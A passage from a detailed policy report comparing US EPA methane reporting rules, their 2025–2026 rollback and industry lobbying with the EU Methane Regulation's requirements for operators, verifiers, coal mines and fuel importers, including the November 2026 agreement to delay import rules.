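The report leaves out almost a third of the methane, even though the measurements are accurate, the factor is unbiased and the company has followed the rules. An operator can do this without first measuring every site in secret, because it knows which sites have new equipment.

The rule guards against the crudest forms of selective measurement. An operator that chooses to measure pneumatic devices must measure all of them at a site, but can spread the work over up to five years. An operator that chooses to measure leaks must measure every leak its survey finds, then add a margin for leaks the survey missed (25% for an infrared camera survey). It can calculate its own average leak for a type of component only once it has at least 50 measurements of that type.

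These conditions stop a company from measuring only its best valves, but the companies with the best equipment can still choose to measure while the others use the defaults. If the 50 good sites in the example belong to one company and the 50 bad ones to another, each company can use a single method at all its sites and the combined total is still 700 tonnes.

A regulator can correct this by requiring every company to measure, as the UN partnership does for its members' largest assets, or by raising the default. With a default of 16 tonnes instead of 10, the good company measures and reports 200 tonnes, the bad one reports 800, and the total is correct. The default should match average emissions among the companies that choose not to measure, which are likely to be higher than the average for all companies. The EPA's percentages for flares have a similar effect, because operators who monitor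 less must assume that their flares destroy a smaller share of the methane.

It is unclear how many companies would exploit the option. Measurement costs money, and some firms already measure for investors or for the UN partnership, even when doing so raises their reported emissions. But the charge would have made the incentive much stronger, since each tonne that measurement removed from a company's reported emissions could have saved it up to $1,500.

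### The case for company-specific factors

In a January 2025 letter to the incoming administration, the American Gas Association asked for more use of "facility- and company-derived emission factors" and advanced measurement technology in Subpart W. The National Security Archive interprets this as a request for less federal oversight and more discretion for companies.

There is still a reasonable argument for the request. National factors don't reflect differences in maintenance, and the field studies showed how poorly the old factors can fit today's industry. A company that samples its own equipment properly should get a more accurate estimate than it would from factors based on other companies' equipment in the 1990s. The UN partnership relies on the same reasoning at Level 4.

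The accuracy of a company's own factor depends on how it draws the sample, and a small sample can mislead as much here as in a national study. Suppose one leak in every hundred is enormous, and these leaks account for most of the methane. The chance that 50 randomly chosen leaks include none of them is 0.99^50, or about 60%. So even a company that samples honestly and meets the EPA's minimum is more likely than not to calculate a factor that omits the largest leaks. That factor would be harder to challenge than a national one because it would be based on the company's own measurements.

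The EPA said in 2024 that it would ask for advice on advanced measurement that summer and at least every two years after that. It issued a first request, but the administration changed before the EPA could carry out the rest of the plan.

### How the government reversed course

The industry began opposing the rule before the administration changed. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which represents the large oil companies, petitioned the EPA to reconsider the rule, and so did the American Exploration & Production Council (AXPC), which represents independent producers. On 26 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the EPA denied their requests on four issues and left the rest open. When most of the rule took effect on 1 January 2025, industry groups sued, and the case is now on hold.

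In March 2025 the EPA (2025) told many smaller producers' associations that it would start a new rulemaking on the issues in their petition, including the calculation methods for gathering facilities. Around the same time Lee Zeldin, the agency's new head, announced that he would reconsider the whole reporting programme. Since then the EPA has had two separate projects, one to change the methods in Subpart W and one to end most of the reporting.

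Congress dealt with the charge first. On 14 March 2025, President Trump signed a resolution that struck down the EPA's November 2024 rule for collecting it (EPA, 2026). The charge itself remained in the 2022 act, so for a few months companies were subject to a charge that nobody had a way to collect. On 4 July, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act postponed the charge so that it first applies to emissions in 2034, and companies will never be billed for emissions from earlier years.

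The EPA's proposal of 16 September 2025 went further than either law. It would permanently end reporting for the 46 industry categories outside Subpart W and for gas distribution, one of Subpart W's ten segments. The other nine segments would stop reporting until reporting year 2034, which the EPA (2025) says is in accordance with the July act. Since the last reports would cover 2024, the record would have a nine-year gap, and anyone preparing a national inventory during that time would lack its main source of industry data. The agency estimated that the whole proposal would save up to $2.4 billion, or $303 million a year.

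The EPA ties reporting to the methane charge, reasoning that if nobody owes anything before 2034, nobody needs to report. But the July act changed the charge's start date without repealing the 2022 act's separate requirement that reports be empirical and accurate. Congress had also funded the reporting programme years before it adopted a methane charge. A court might well have to decide whether postponing the charge allows the EPA to suspend reporting.

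While the proposal was pending, the deadline for 2025 data kept moving:

| When the EPA acted | Deadline for reports on 2025 |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 31 March 2026 |
| September 2025 (proposed only) | 10 June 2026 |
| February 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
| October 2026 | 10 March 2027 |

The EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) made only the February change and left the rest of the proposal for later. The October change, which the EPA (2026) announced on its reporting website, was an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. The agency wanted more time to consider comments on its proposal, and wanted companies to benefit from any changes it might still make for 2025.

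As of early December 2026, the EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule on the suspension. The 2024 rule therefore remains law, and companies still have to keep the records it requires. Some may have filed their 2025 reports early, but none has had to. If the EPA does nothing more, reports for 2025 will be due on 10 March 2027 and those for 2026 three weeks later. If it adopts the suspension as proposed, companies will not have to report data under the new methods until 2035.

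### Why large companies wanted to keep the programme

API, AXPC, ExxonMobil, Shell, the American Gas Association and the US Chamber of Commerce all asked the EPA to keep the reporting programme and improve it.

They had practical reasons. Investors and customers ask for emissions figures, and companies can give them numbers calculated by a common method and filed with the government. API's comments mentioned the chance to show progress on emissions, as well as tax credits for carbon capture, hydrogen and biofuels, which companies find easier to claim with official data. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* adds that businesses need the data to meet foreign legal requirements, which matters to those that export gas to Europe. The gas utilities also preferred a single federal system to what their lawyer called a "byzantine"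 set of conflicting ones. API's president, Mike Sommers, cited reputation in October 2025, saying, "We know how important emissions reduction is for our social license to operate."

The same groups were asking for easier rules. API met EPA staff about Subpart W in early March 2025 and at least three more times that year. Fieldnotes counts at least 38 discussions of methane rules between the industry and the EPA in the administration's first year. AXPC's view of the Super Emitter Program shifted with the political climate. In May 2024 it told the EPA that the programme served "an important function" but should not trigger compulsory repairs and reports. A year later it called the programme a "significant strain on resources" and recommended dropping it, or at least modelling it on an older voluntary scheme that few companies had joined.

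Critics see a single strategy in this. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, told the National Security Archive that "oil and gas CEOs will always support weak rules they already comply with." Both investigations quote a BP executive's notes from 2017, which describe starting with voluntary measures so that "that (and not much more) becomes the regulation". The notes concern a voluntary programme that API had founded, not Subpart W, but they show that at least one senior executive thought this way.

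A less sinister explanation also fits most of the facts. Companies value the EPA's database because other people trust it, so a low figure there is more useful to them than one on their own website. This gives them reason both to defend the database and to resist methods that would raise their figures. These aims conflict only if the methods become so weak that investors and foreign buyers stop trusting the results, which is a real risk after a decade of field studies.

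### Why some producers wanted it ended

Continental Resources, the oil company of the billionaire Harold Hamm, and his trade group, the Domestic Energy Producers Alliance, asked the EPA to eliminate the programme. Continental has been privately owned since 2022, so it has no public shareholders to satisfy, and it sells mainly oil at home, so it gains little from emissions records that help others sell gas abroad. These factors probably contributed to its request, though dislike of federal regulation may be enough to explain it.

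Small producers object mainly to the cost. The Independent Petroleum Association of America (IPAA) focuses on wells that produce no more than 15 barrels of oil equivalent a day, and it welcomed the EPA's decision to reconsider the 2024 rule. According to Oil & Gas 360's *IPAA urges EPA reset of regulations for low-production U.S. wells*, the association argues that the rule's definition of a facility and its emission factors could impose disproportionate costs on thousands of small operators. Because the rule combines all of an operator's wells in a basin, a firm with many low-producing wells may have to do a complicated calculation just to show that it is below the 25,000-tonne threshold. If the default factors are too high for its wells, its calculated total may not fall below that threshold.

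The EPA estimated that the rule would add $169.4 million a year in labour costs, four times its first estimate, which it revised after companies commented on the proposal. Operation and maintenance would add another $14.1 million, bringing the average to nearly $60,000 for each of the roughly 3,100 reporting facilities. That is a negligible sum for a large producer, but it could be a good part of the year's profit for an operator whose wells barely break even.

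However, exempting these wells would leave a large gap in reported emissions. The National Security Archive cites recent studies in which low-producing wells supply about 6% of US oil and gas but emit roughly half of the industry's methane. A small well can leak as much as a large one, and its owner has less gas to sell and less money for repairs. The operators with the strongest complaint about cost may therefore be responsible for much of the methane that the reports were meant to cover.

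The Ohio Oil and Gas Association suggested, as a compromise, that the EPA keep the programme but make it voluntary. The University of Texas at Austin is working on a similar "bridge" programme, called Open GHGRP, that companies could join if federal reporting stops. Either would preserve some data. But while the 2024 rule let companies choose how to report, a voluntary programme would also let them choose not to, and those with the worst figures would have the least reason to take part. Some states are expanding their own compulsory reporting, but Texas, which emits more greenhouse gases than any other state, has no such requirement.

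## What the EU Methane Regulation requires of operators inside the EU

For many sources, the US rule of 2024 lets operators choose between measuring emissions and using a default factor. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2024) removes that choice in stages. Oil and gas operators could still use generic factors in their first reports, due in August 2025. By 5 February 2027, they have to report source-level figures backed by measurements of whole sites. The law covers wells, processing plants, pipelines, gas storage, city gas networks, liquefied gas terminals, and coal mines.

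### The evidence the lawmakers used

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, announced in October 2020 that it would make methane reporting compulsory, and proposed the regulation in December 2021. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) cites Alvarez and colleagues' finding that US emissions were about 60% above the official figure. It also cites a worldwide satellite study of very large releases, and infrared surveys in which the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, found leaks at gas sites in several EU countries.

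None of this showed how much methane the EU's own inventories were missing. The Commission acknowledged that default factors could be too high or too low for a given source, and that nobody knew which, or by how much.

It had better evidence of how little governments and companies knew. Eleven member states used only the simplest method, usually with default factors, for gas pipelines and storage. For city networks, almost half did the same or reported nothing. In an industry survey, 6 of 11 distribution companies and 10 of 29 transmission companies said they did not quantify their leaks. In April 2021 the Commission asked national governments what methane rules they had, but by September none had answered directly.

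The lawmakers take the same position in the recitals, the opening paragraphs that give their reasons for the law. They cite no field study by name, but object that national reports based on emission factors leave the origin, frequency and size of emissions uncertain. They still rely on those inventories for the claim that more than half of the energy sector's direct methane emissions are unintentional. One of the law's purposes was to find out how inaccurate the EU's own figures were, which lawmakers did not know when they passed it.

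### What the law takes from the UN partnership

The lawmakers state that the regulation "builds on the relevant parts of the OGMP 2.0 framework", and its three reporting stages closely follow the partnership's Levels 3, 4 and 5. Companies use the partnership's template until the Commission issues its own. They may also follow the partnership's technical guidance, but only documents approved by 4 August 2024. This excludes UNEP's July 2026 clarification, which lets a company use one technology for both its source-level and site-level estimates.

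The law is stricter than the partnership in other respects. National authorities must publish each report within three months, including the type and location of the sources, whereas UNEP keeps figures for individual assets confidential unless the company agrees to release them. Under the law, a company may withhold trade secrets but must say what kind of information it left out and why. The partnership also lets members keep using generic factors for minor sources, but the regulation's text contains no such exemption. Carreras and colleagues present the EU law as an example for other governments that want to build on the partnership.

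### The reporting steps

| Due date | Assets the company operates | Assets it owns but does not operate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Estimate for every source, generic factors allowed | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Source-level quantification, by measurement where possible | – |
| 5 February 2027 | The same plus site-level measurement, checked by a verifier; then every year by 31 May | Source-level quantification |
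| 5 August 2028 | – | The same plus site-level measurement, checked by a verifier; then every year by 31 May |

Each report covers the latest calendar year for which data is available. A company that owns a stake in an asset it doesn't operate reports its share of the emissions, unless the operator has already reported the asset. For example, a firm with 30% of a field that emits 1,000 tonnes would report 300 tonnes. Since nearly every asset in the EU should have an operator that reports, the later dates probably affect few companies.

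"Direct measurement" in the regulation means measuring a source with a suitable device. Where that isn't possible, the operator has to use a specific emission factor, which the law defines as one derived from direct measurements. Suppose a gas network has 400 similar pressure-reducing stations and the operator can measure only 40 of them. If those 40 emit an average of 12 grams of methane an hour each, the operator can apply that figure to all 400 and report 42 tonnes a year.

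The law's definition of "quantification" also allows simulations and engineering calculations where direct measurement is not "feasible", but it doesn't specify when that is the case. A strict authority could reject a simulated figure for a storage tank because a crew can walk up to the tank, while a lenient one could accept it. Simulations of this kind missed the open hatches in the United States, and the site-level measurement is the main protection against that error.

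When the site-level result differs from the sum of the source-level emissions by a "statistically significant" amount, the operator must notify the authority without delay. It must then investigate, consider further measurements, correct its figures where appropriate, and report the outcome no later than the next reporting period. If the authority finds the explanation inadequate, it can ask for more information or further action.

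The regulation doesn't specify a test for significance. In the earlier gas-plant example, an aircraft reading of 170 kilograms an hour passed the lenient test of overlapping ranges but failed the stricter test of combined error. Only an operator who used the stricter test would have to notify the authority and investigate.

Operators also have to repair or replace leaking components. In the more sensitive of the two kinds of leak survey, this applies to any component above ground that emits at least 1 gram an hour. If operators can't do the work immediately, they have to try within five days and finish within 30, with some exceptions. The law also bans routine flaring and most venting, and requires flares designed to destroy at least 99% of the methane.

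The regulation sets no cap on the total methane emissions an oil or gas operator may report. The 2021 proposal contained no binding reduction target, according to the Commission's answers as republished by EUbusiness. A company therefore breaks no limit if its reported total rises after an aerial survey, which gives it less reason to avoid finding methane. That could change in August 2030, when under the 2024 text EU producers have to show that fuel sold under new contracts is below a maximum methane intensity.

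### Verifiers, inspectors and fines

Starting with the site-level stage, a company needs an independent verifier to approve its report before filing. The verifier is normally a firm accredited by a national accreditation body, and it may not own an oil, gas or coal company or belong to one. It checks the choice of emission factors, the sampling and the calculations, and makes announced and unannounced site visits where relevant. It can approve a report only with "reasonable assurance", a higher standard than the limited assurance Cheniere obtained for its methane figures. If the verifier does not approve the report, the company has to revise it.

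National authorities carry out their own inspections and may measure emissions during them. They had to complete the first routine inspection by 5 May 2026, and later ones must be no more than three years apart. After a serious breach, the next inspection must follow within ten months.

Fines can reach 20% of a company's annual turnover, and must at least cancel out what it gained by breaking the rules. The Ecologic Institute, a Berlin research institute, concludes that the maximum fine would be lawful only for intentional, exceptionally serious and repeated violations that a company neither remedied nor helped the authorities to resolve.

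Every EU country must punish failure to file a required report or its verification statement. The regulation does not list filing a figure that later proves too low as a separate offence. An authority could argue that such a report fails to meet the regulation's requirements, but it would probably have to show more than an honest error to justify a large fine.

### Coal mines

Coal mines were the largest source of methane in the EU's energy sector in 2019, according to the EU inventory. Underground mines emitted 828,000 tonnes and surface mines 166,000. Underground mines already monitor methane because it can explode, and most of it leaves through ventilation shafts and drainage systems, where instruments can measure it.

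The regulation requires underground mine operators to measure emissions from every exhaust shaft continuously, with a reading at least once a minute, and to keep the equipment running more than 90% of the time. The permitted error for each shaft is 5% or 500 tonnes a year, whichever is lower. For a shaft that emits 20,000 tonnes a year, the limit is therefore 2.5%, which is far smaller than the error in aircraft measurements of a gas plant.

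Methane from a surface mine seeps out over a wide area, so operators there still use emission factors, which they must derive for each coal deposit and update every quarter. Operators of surface and underground mines needed to get their reports verified, starting with the first in August 2025.

From 2027, the law also bars underground mines that produce coal for fuel from venting methane through their shafts, except in an emergency, if they emit more than 5 tonnes of methane per 1,000 tonnes of coal. The threshold falls to 3 tonnes in 2031. Governments must list underground mines closed since August 1954 and ensure that the methane still escaping from them is measured.

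### When a satellite contradicts a report

The regulation requires the Commission to set up three public tools for outside scrutiny. A transparency database, due by 5 February 2026, collects the reports and marks which information independent parties have verified. A monitoring tool, due by 5 August 2026, uses satellites and other data to show the location and size of large releases. A rapid reaction mechanism, due in February 2026, covers sources that emit more than 100 kilograms of methane an hour.

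When the Commission learns of such a release, it must promptly notify the country concerned and, where feasible, the producer. It asks what happened and when the company will stop the leak, and must try to verify the answer. It may use existing systems for this, such as UNEP's satellite alerts. Only 10 countries have reached an 80% response rate to those alerts, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies, which funds the system.

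The mechanism is designed to stop the leak and doesn't require the company to revise its annual report. A satellite might detect 1.2 tonnes of methane an hour at a compressor station that reported 50 tonnes for the year. At that rate, the station would emit its reported total in 42 hours, so someone has to establish how long the release lasted before the detection can show that the report is wrong. If the release was a six-hour maintenance job, it added about 7 tonnes and the report may be right. If it lasted ten days, it added 288 tonnes and the report is far too low.

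Anyone can file a complaint with the national authority. The authority must inspect within ten months if the evidence is sufficient; otherwise, it must explain its refusal within two months. Authorities and verifiers must also consider what UNEP's methane observatory publishes and "other relevant internationally available information", which could well include a plume image published by a university. Under the US rule, an operator could ignore the same image unless it arrived through the Super Emitter Program.

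Most satellites can't detect releases as small as 100 kilograms an hour, so the Commission would need aircraft, or commercial satellites aimed at particular sites, to find many of the releases the mechanism covers.

### The first two rounds

Each government had to name its authority by 5 February 2025, but many were late. On 17 July, less than three weeks before the first reports were due, the European Commission (2025) sent formal notices to nine countries that had not named one, including Italy and Spain. BTA's *EC Urges Bulgaria, Austria to Comply with Methane Regulation* reports that Bulgaria and Austria still had not done so by the next stage of the procedure.

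Germany's first published figures were incomplete. By late October 2025 about two-thirds of its gas distributors had filed, according to Bloomberg's *Europe's First Bid to Track Methane Emissions Is Falling Short* (2025). They reported 7,700 tonnes, which may be roughly 30% too low. Missing reports could account for nearly all of that gap, since the total would be about 11,500 tonnes if the remaining third leak at the same rate, even if every filed report is accurate. The environment ministry said response rates are typically imperfect in a first year.

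Satellites can do little to check the German figure. An annual total of 7,700 tonnes averages less than 900 kilograms an hour across the country's whole distribution network, and many satellites can't detect a single source that small.

The second round, in February 2026, was the first to require source-level quantification, but the database meant to combine the results was not ready. The European Commission later scheduled the database's launch for September 2026. The public profiles of each country's and company's methane performance, due in August 2026, also depend on it.

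### The operators' complaints and the Commission's answers

German local utilities told Bloomberg that reporting was a significant burden "with little benefit to show". The Commission had argued in 2021 that most of the measures would be cost-effective because companies can sell the gas they save. That argument is weak for distributors, because 7,700 tonnes of methane is worth only about €6 million a year at an assumed price of €50 per megawatt-hour, and they have to survey hundreds of thousands of kilometres of pipe. A better response to the utilities is that the law requires energy regulators to take efficient compliance costs into account when they set network charges, so customers pay for the surveys.

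Companies also complain that they don't know exactly how to comply. The regulation provides for European standards for measuring methane, and until these apply, operators must follow "state-of-the-art industry practices". In June 2026, a joint industry statement published by Cefic (2026), the chemical industry's association, said that standards, methods and resources for MRV were still missing. Eurogas' *Industry position on DG ENER Guidance on penalties and compliance pathways* (2026) made the same complaint in August and listed accreditation and verification among the unfinished parts. Both documents mainly concern imports, but EU operators depend on the same standards and verifiers.

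Environmental groups acknowledge a problem with verifiers but consider it easy to fix. In AirClim's *Joint CSO letter Energy Council 25 June 2026* (2026), they write that national bodies hesitate to accredit anyone because there is no approved EU framework for the task, and that the Commission already has the power to issue guidance.

The Commission responded in July, mostly to help importers. In *Commission provides clarity on how to effectively implement EU rules* (2026), it admitted that most member states still had no penalty rules, nearly a year after the deadline. It recommended that governments suspend penalties from 2027 to 2029 to protect energy supplies, but the duties themselves stayed in force. The November 2026 deal then postponed importers' duties and methane intensity reporting, according to The Brussels Times.

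EU operators' first site-level reports should therefore still be due on 5 February 2027. A company that has measured everything on time but can't find an accredited verifier couldn't file a complete report, and a missing verification statement is one of the offences that member states must punish. An authority could reasonably waive the fine, since it has to consider whether the company was negligent and how much it cooperated.

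## The EU's equivalence rules for imported oil, gas and coal

Most of the methane linked to the fossil fuels the EU uses escapes in other countries, where EU authorities can't inspect wells or fine operators. The methane regulation therefore places duties on importers, who must eventually prove that foreign producers measure, report and verify their methane as strictly as EU producers must, a test known as MRV equivalence. The equivalence requirement was due to begin in January 2027, but in November 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it by two years.

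### What importers report and what they must prove

Article 27 of the regulation, as adopted in 2024, requires importers only to report information. They had to send their national authority a first report by 5 May 2025 and must send a new one by 31 May each year. The report must name the exporter or producer, the country where the fuel was produced and the countries it passed through. For oil and gas, it must also state whether the producer measures its methane at source and site level, which methods it uses and whether an independent party checks the figures. An importer that can't get this information must justify the gap and describe what it did to fill it.

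Article 28 sets the equivalence test, and the importer's duty depends on the contract's date. Contracts concluded or renewed on or after 4 August 2024 may cover only fuel from producers with equivalent MRV. For older contracts, the importer must make "all reasonable efforts" to get the same assurance, for example by trying to amend the contract, and report the results every year. A 20-year gas contract signed in July 2024 could therefore remain under this weaker duty until 2044.

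Importers can prove equivalence for individual producers. An oil or gas producer needs independent verification as strict as the EU's, and must either report methane in a way equivalent to the EU's rules or report at Level 5 of OGMP 2.0. A coal producer also needs verification, along with reporting equivalent to the EU's rules for mines.

Alternatively, the Commission can recognise a country's rules as equivalent, so importers don't have to prove equivalence for each contract. The country's law must require source-level and site-level quantification and independent verification, and its authorities must supervise and enforce the rules effectively. The Commission can withdraw the status if the country fails to meet these requirements, in law or in practice, for at least 12 months. The United States would have struggled to qualify even under its 2024 reporting rule, which doesn't require site-level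 measurement. The EPA now proposes to suspend that rule.

Equivalence depends on how well a producer measures its methane emissions, not on how much it emits. A hypothetical cargo of 70,000 tonnes of liquefied natural gas (LNG) contains about 3.5 million gigajoules of energy. Producing that energy would release about 560 tonnes of methane at 0.16 kilograms per gigajoule, the rate satellite researchers found for the Permian basin, and about 90 tonnes at 0.025 kilograms per gigajoule, roughly the average companies reported for Level 5 assets. A cargo produced at either rate would pass if the producer's reports were equivalent and a verifier had approved them.

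Only Article 29 limits emissions. Under the 2024 text, importers and EU producers had to report the methane intensity of their fuel by August 2028. From August 2030, they had to show that fuel sold under new contracts was below a maximum intensity. The Commission would first publish a calculation method and then an assessment of how different limits would affect supply, competitiveness and global emissions. It hasn't set the limits yet, so nobody knows how much imported fuel would exceed them.

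### A cargo from many wells

Suppose the 70,000-tonne cargo leaves a terminal on the US Gulf coast for Germany. Its gas came from thousands of wells belonging to dozens of companies. Gathering pipelines mixed it on the way to processing plants, and long-distance pipelines mixed it again with gas from other basins. The terminal bought some of the gas directly from producers and some at a trading hub, where the seller may have bought it from another trader. The German importer may have bought the cargo from a trading company and have no contract with the terminal.

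By the time the gas reaches the ship, nobody can tell which molecules came from which well. The importer therefore has to rely on purchase records. In this example, the records show:

- 28,000 tonnes from producers with verified Level 5 reports;
- 21,000 tonnes from named producers that still use generic emission factors;
- 21,000 tonnes from a hub, with no producer named.

The importer has good evidence for 40% of the cargo. That isn't enough under a new contract, which can cover only fuel that meets the test. The importer could ask the terminal to buy from other producers, but the terminal also serves customers in Asia who don't ask for this evidence. It could also ask the hub traders for the producers' names, but the traders may not have them and would have to ask the companies that sold to them.

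Crude oil is also hard to trace when several fields share a pipeline or storage tank. Gas that flows from one offshore field through a dedicated pipeline is much easier to trace, because the importer can name the producer and get its report.

### Trace-and-claim and certificates

In a December 2025 note to energy ministers, *Implementation solutions for the import requirements of Regulation (EU) 2024/1787*, the European Commission proposed ways to address the problem. It pointed out that the law doesn't prescribe any particular form of evidence. Where a chain of contracts connects the importer to the producer, each seller can pass the methane data on to the next buyer. For mixed supplies, the Commission proposed two other solutions, which a network of national authorities had examined and found workable.

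In the first, "trace-and-claim", a record of the producer's methane data passes from seller to buyer with each sale of the fuel, including sales on exchanges and at trading hubs. If a producer with a verified report sells 1,000 tonnes of gas at a hub, the buyer receives a claim to 1,000 tonnes of verified gas, although the gas it takes out of the pipe may come from somewhere else. The German importer would need an unbroken chain of such claims for all 70,000 tonnes.

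The second solution is certification. The law firm Linklaters' *EU Methane Regulation* (2026) describes it as an alternative to physical or contractual tracking. A certification company checks a producer's evidence and issues certificates that importers can obtain. The German importer could keep its 28,000 well-documented tonnes and buy certificates for the other 42,000, perhaps from a producer whose gas went to a power station in Ohio.

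Certificates are cheap and simple, but they can also let importers comply without changing anything. The IEA warns that separating certificates from physical supply could weaken an import standard, because importers could buy them from low-intensity producers that don't directly export the fuel. Suppose a country produces 1,000 units of gas and sells 100 of them to the EU. If 13% of its production is at Level 5, as in the United States in 2024, and has passed verification, its producers can issue 130 certificates. EU importers need only 100, so they can cover every purchase even if no other producer buys a measuring instrument. If they needed 200, there would be too few certificates, their price would rise and more producers would have a reason to measure.

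Trace-and-claim reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An exporter could direct its verified gas to Europe and send the rest to buyers who don't ask about methane. However, it would have to arrange actual sales along the chain, and it couldn't use gas already sold to the power station in Ohio.

Environmental groups strongly prefer trace-and-claim. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Joint NGO Position Paper COM Recommendations on Model Clauses* calls certificates that trade independently of the fuel "inherently flawed", citing double counting, cherry-picking and large-scale fraud. The groups also doubt that certification would reduce emissions, because methane intensity varies widely between and within basins. For instance, a certificate giving only a Permian average would hide the large difference between the basin's New Mexico and Texas sides.

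The Clean Air Task Force's *Proposed Certification Criteria for Implementation of the EU Methane Emissions Regulation* (2026) instead asks the Commission to clarify the safeguards for both kinds of tracking. In July 2026, the Commission partly addressed the fraud concern by recommending minimum criteria meant to stop anyone from issuing a certificate twice or claiming the same fuel twice. National authorities still decide which evidence to accept, so the same certificate could in principle pass in one country and fail in another. To reduce that risk, the Commission had asked governments to declare their intentions jointly.

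### Penalties without an import ban

Under the regulation, fuel that fails the test can still enter the EU and be sold, but the importer risks a fine from its national authority. The maximum fine is 20% of annual turnover, the same as for EU operators. Authorities cannot impose penalties on importers if doing so would endanger energy supply.

Importers found this combination hard to plan for. At an assumed price of €50 per megawatt-hour, the 70,000-tonne cargo is worth about €49 million. An importer with a turnover of €10 billion could theoretically be fined €2 billion, about the value of 40 such cargoes. Authorities would be very unlikely to impose a fine that large for missing methane data, but most governments had no penalty rules, so a company negotiating a long contract had no official scale for estimating its likely fine.

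In July 2026 the Commission recommended suspending penalties until the end of 2029, which only partly eased this worry. A senior EU official told Argus Media that the suspension would not cover "deliberate" fraud (*EU recommends three-year pause on methane penalties*, 2026). National courts have to take the recommendation into account, but governments don't have to follow it.

Ecologic Institute's *EU Methane Regulation Article 27* argued against a leaked draft on the grounds that there was no plausible basis for a grace period on the annual information reports. The wording of Article 27 supports that view, since an importer can already comply even if its supplier refuses to answer. The objection is much weaker for Article 28, where importers need evidence that only other companies can provide.

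### The case for delay

Importers and exporters argued that the EU was asking for documents the market couldn't yet supply. Agence Europe's *European Commission considers three-year postponement of sanctions against energy importers* reports on the leaked draft of May 2026. In another Agence Europe report, eleven European oil and gas companies said they "fully support" the aim of cutting methane but considered the 2027 equivalence duty unfeasible. They asked the EU to suspend it, citing contractual complexity and compliance risks for importers.

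The partnership's own figures support them on timing. UNEP expected only about a quarter of world production, and less than 40% of US production, to be at Level 5 in 2027, though Norway and Qatar were much further ahead. These figures don't show exactly how much fuel would have failed to qualify, because producers can also qualify with reporting equivalent to the EU's rules. But every producer needs a verifier on either route, and verifiers were scarce.

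The industry also warned of shortages, citing a supply study by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. In any study of this kind, the amount of fuel without the right documents is an upper limit on the shortage, not a forecast. If 40 of every 100 cargoes lacked documents but sellers sent only 5 of them to other buyers, Europe would lose 5 cargoes, not 40. A sudden loss of all undocumented fuel is very unlikely because the law contains no import ban, the Commission doesn't require physical tracing, and authorities may not impose penalties that endanger supply.

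The industry has a stronger case about the effect on contracts. According to Linklaters, importers said the missing penalty rules were preventing them from signing or renewing contracts and made suppliers more likely to terminate existing ones. Even if no authority ever issues a fine, a seller can respond to the legal risk by asking for a higher price or choosing a buyer in Asia. These effects mattered more after February 2026, when conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz and Europe had to compete for a smaller supply.

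The US government and France also pressed for a delay, according to B.T.'s *EU vil udsætte nye regler for metanudledning med et år* (2026), which cites Reuters. *Europe Softens, Doesn’t Eliminate, Crazy Methane Import Standard*, from the industry blog Marcellus Drilling News, had already linked the two tracking solutions of December 2025 to pressure from the Trump administration.

Washington can reasonably argue that the EU is in effect setting reporting rules for wells in Texas, whose owners sell much of their gas to Americans and have no say in EU law. Jonathan Stern of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies told Chemistry World that requiring MRV "in a foreign country makes this quite complicated". But the legal duty falls on companies in the EU, and governments often set conditions for goods that enter their markets. The objection that US gas is too mixed to trace is also much weaker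 since the Commission accepted certificates. The administration's own plan to end federal reporting would make compliance harder for US exporters by removing an official record that they could have used as part of their evidence.

### The case for keeping the rules

Net imports meet about 60% of the EU's demand for fossil fuels, according to Climate Analytics (2026), a climate research institute. Supporters of the rules therefore argue that a methane law limited to EU wells and pipelines would leave out most of the production that supplies Europe. They also argue that importers have some influence over their suppliers, because a producer that ignores a foreign regulator may still listen to a large customer.

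Supporters also question whether delay makes Europe's supply more secure. The Commission itself argued in July that tackling leaks improves energy security, since producers can sell the gas they save. This is true, but the amounts are modest. At the 1.6% loss rate that MethaneAIR found in US basins, stopping every leak would add less than 2% to the gas that producers could sell. The extra gas is a good reason to cut methane, but because repairs take time and the volumes are small, it would do little to offset the sudden closure of a shipping route.

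The Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, has estimated how much the import rules could reduce emissions. Any such estimate depends heavily on the maximum methane intensity assumed under Article 29, because the limits haven't been set yet. Measurement can reduce emissions by showing producers what to repair, but Article 28 doesn't require foreign producers to make the repairs. An estimate also has to account for trade. If Europe buys only cleaner gas and other countries buy the rest, the methane intensity of Europe's imports falls while global emissions stay the same.

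Other critics shared the eleven companies' support for the aim and also objected to its execution, but some of them wanted stricter rules. The environmental groups welcomed the Commission's work on contract clauses but objected to certificates. Although both support the aim, their criticism is hard to reconcile with the industry's. Direct tracing gives buyers better evidence about the fuel they buy, but it requires more cooperation from every trader in the chain. Certificates can work with existing supply chains, but they give the importer little information about its own cargo. A delay gives companies time to build tracking systems, but the EU would still have to decide how much weak evidence to accept.

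### How one year became two

In December 2025 the Commission warned that reopening the law would create unnecessary uncertainty. In June 2026, 16 EU governments asked for a three-year delay. They told the Commission that a non-binding recommendation would leave importers with too much legal uncertainty when they negotiated long-term contracts. In July Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, still rejected a pause.

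By October, as energy prices rose, the Commission had changed its mind. Its energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, promised to limit the delay to one year, according to the headline of Reuters' *EU to delay methane emissions rules for one year and no more* (2026). The Commission formally proposed the delay on 14 October to relieve pressure on importers and give them more time, as Xinhua's *EU proposes one-year delay to methane import rules* (2026) reports. Climate policy experts and investor groups had already warned against weakening the regulation, according to McKenna's *EU Weighs Delaying Methane Rules as Energy Prices Rise* (2026).

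On 22 October, Parliament asked for a three-year delay. The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament backs methane rules deadline for fossil imports* (2026) reports that Parliament's version would also have given EU operators three more years for their verified site-level reports. Fuel from countries under EU import sanctions would have got no extra time. On 6 November the Council, which represents the member states, backed the Commission's proposed one-year delay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane emissions rules amid energy security concerns* (2026). On 19 November, negotiators agreed on a two-year delay.

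| Duty | 2024 law | Commission and Council | Parliament | Deal of 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importers' MRV duties begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Three-year delay | 1 January 2029 |
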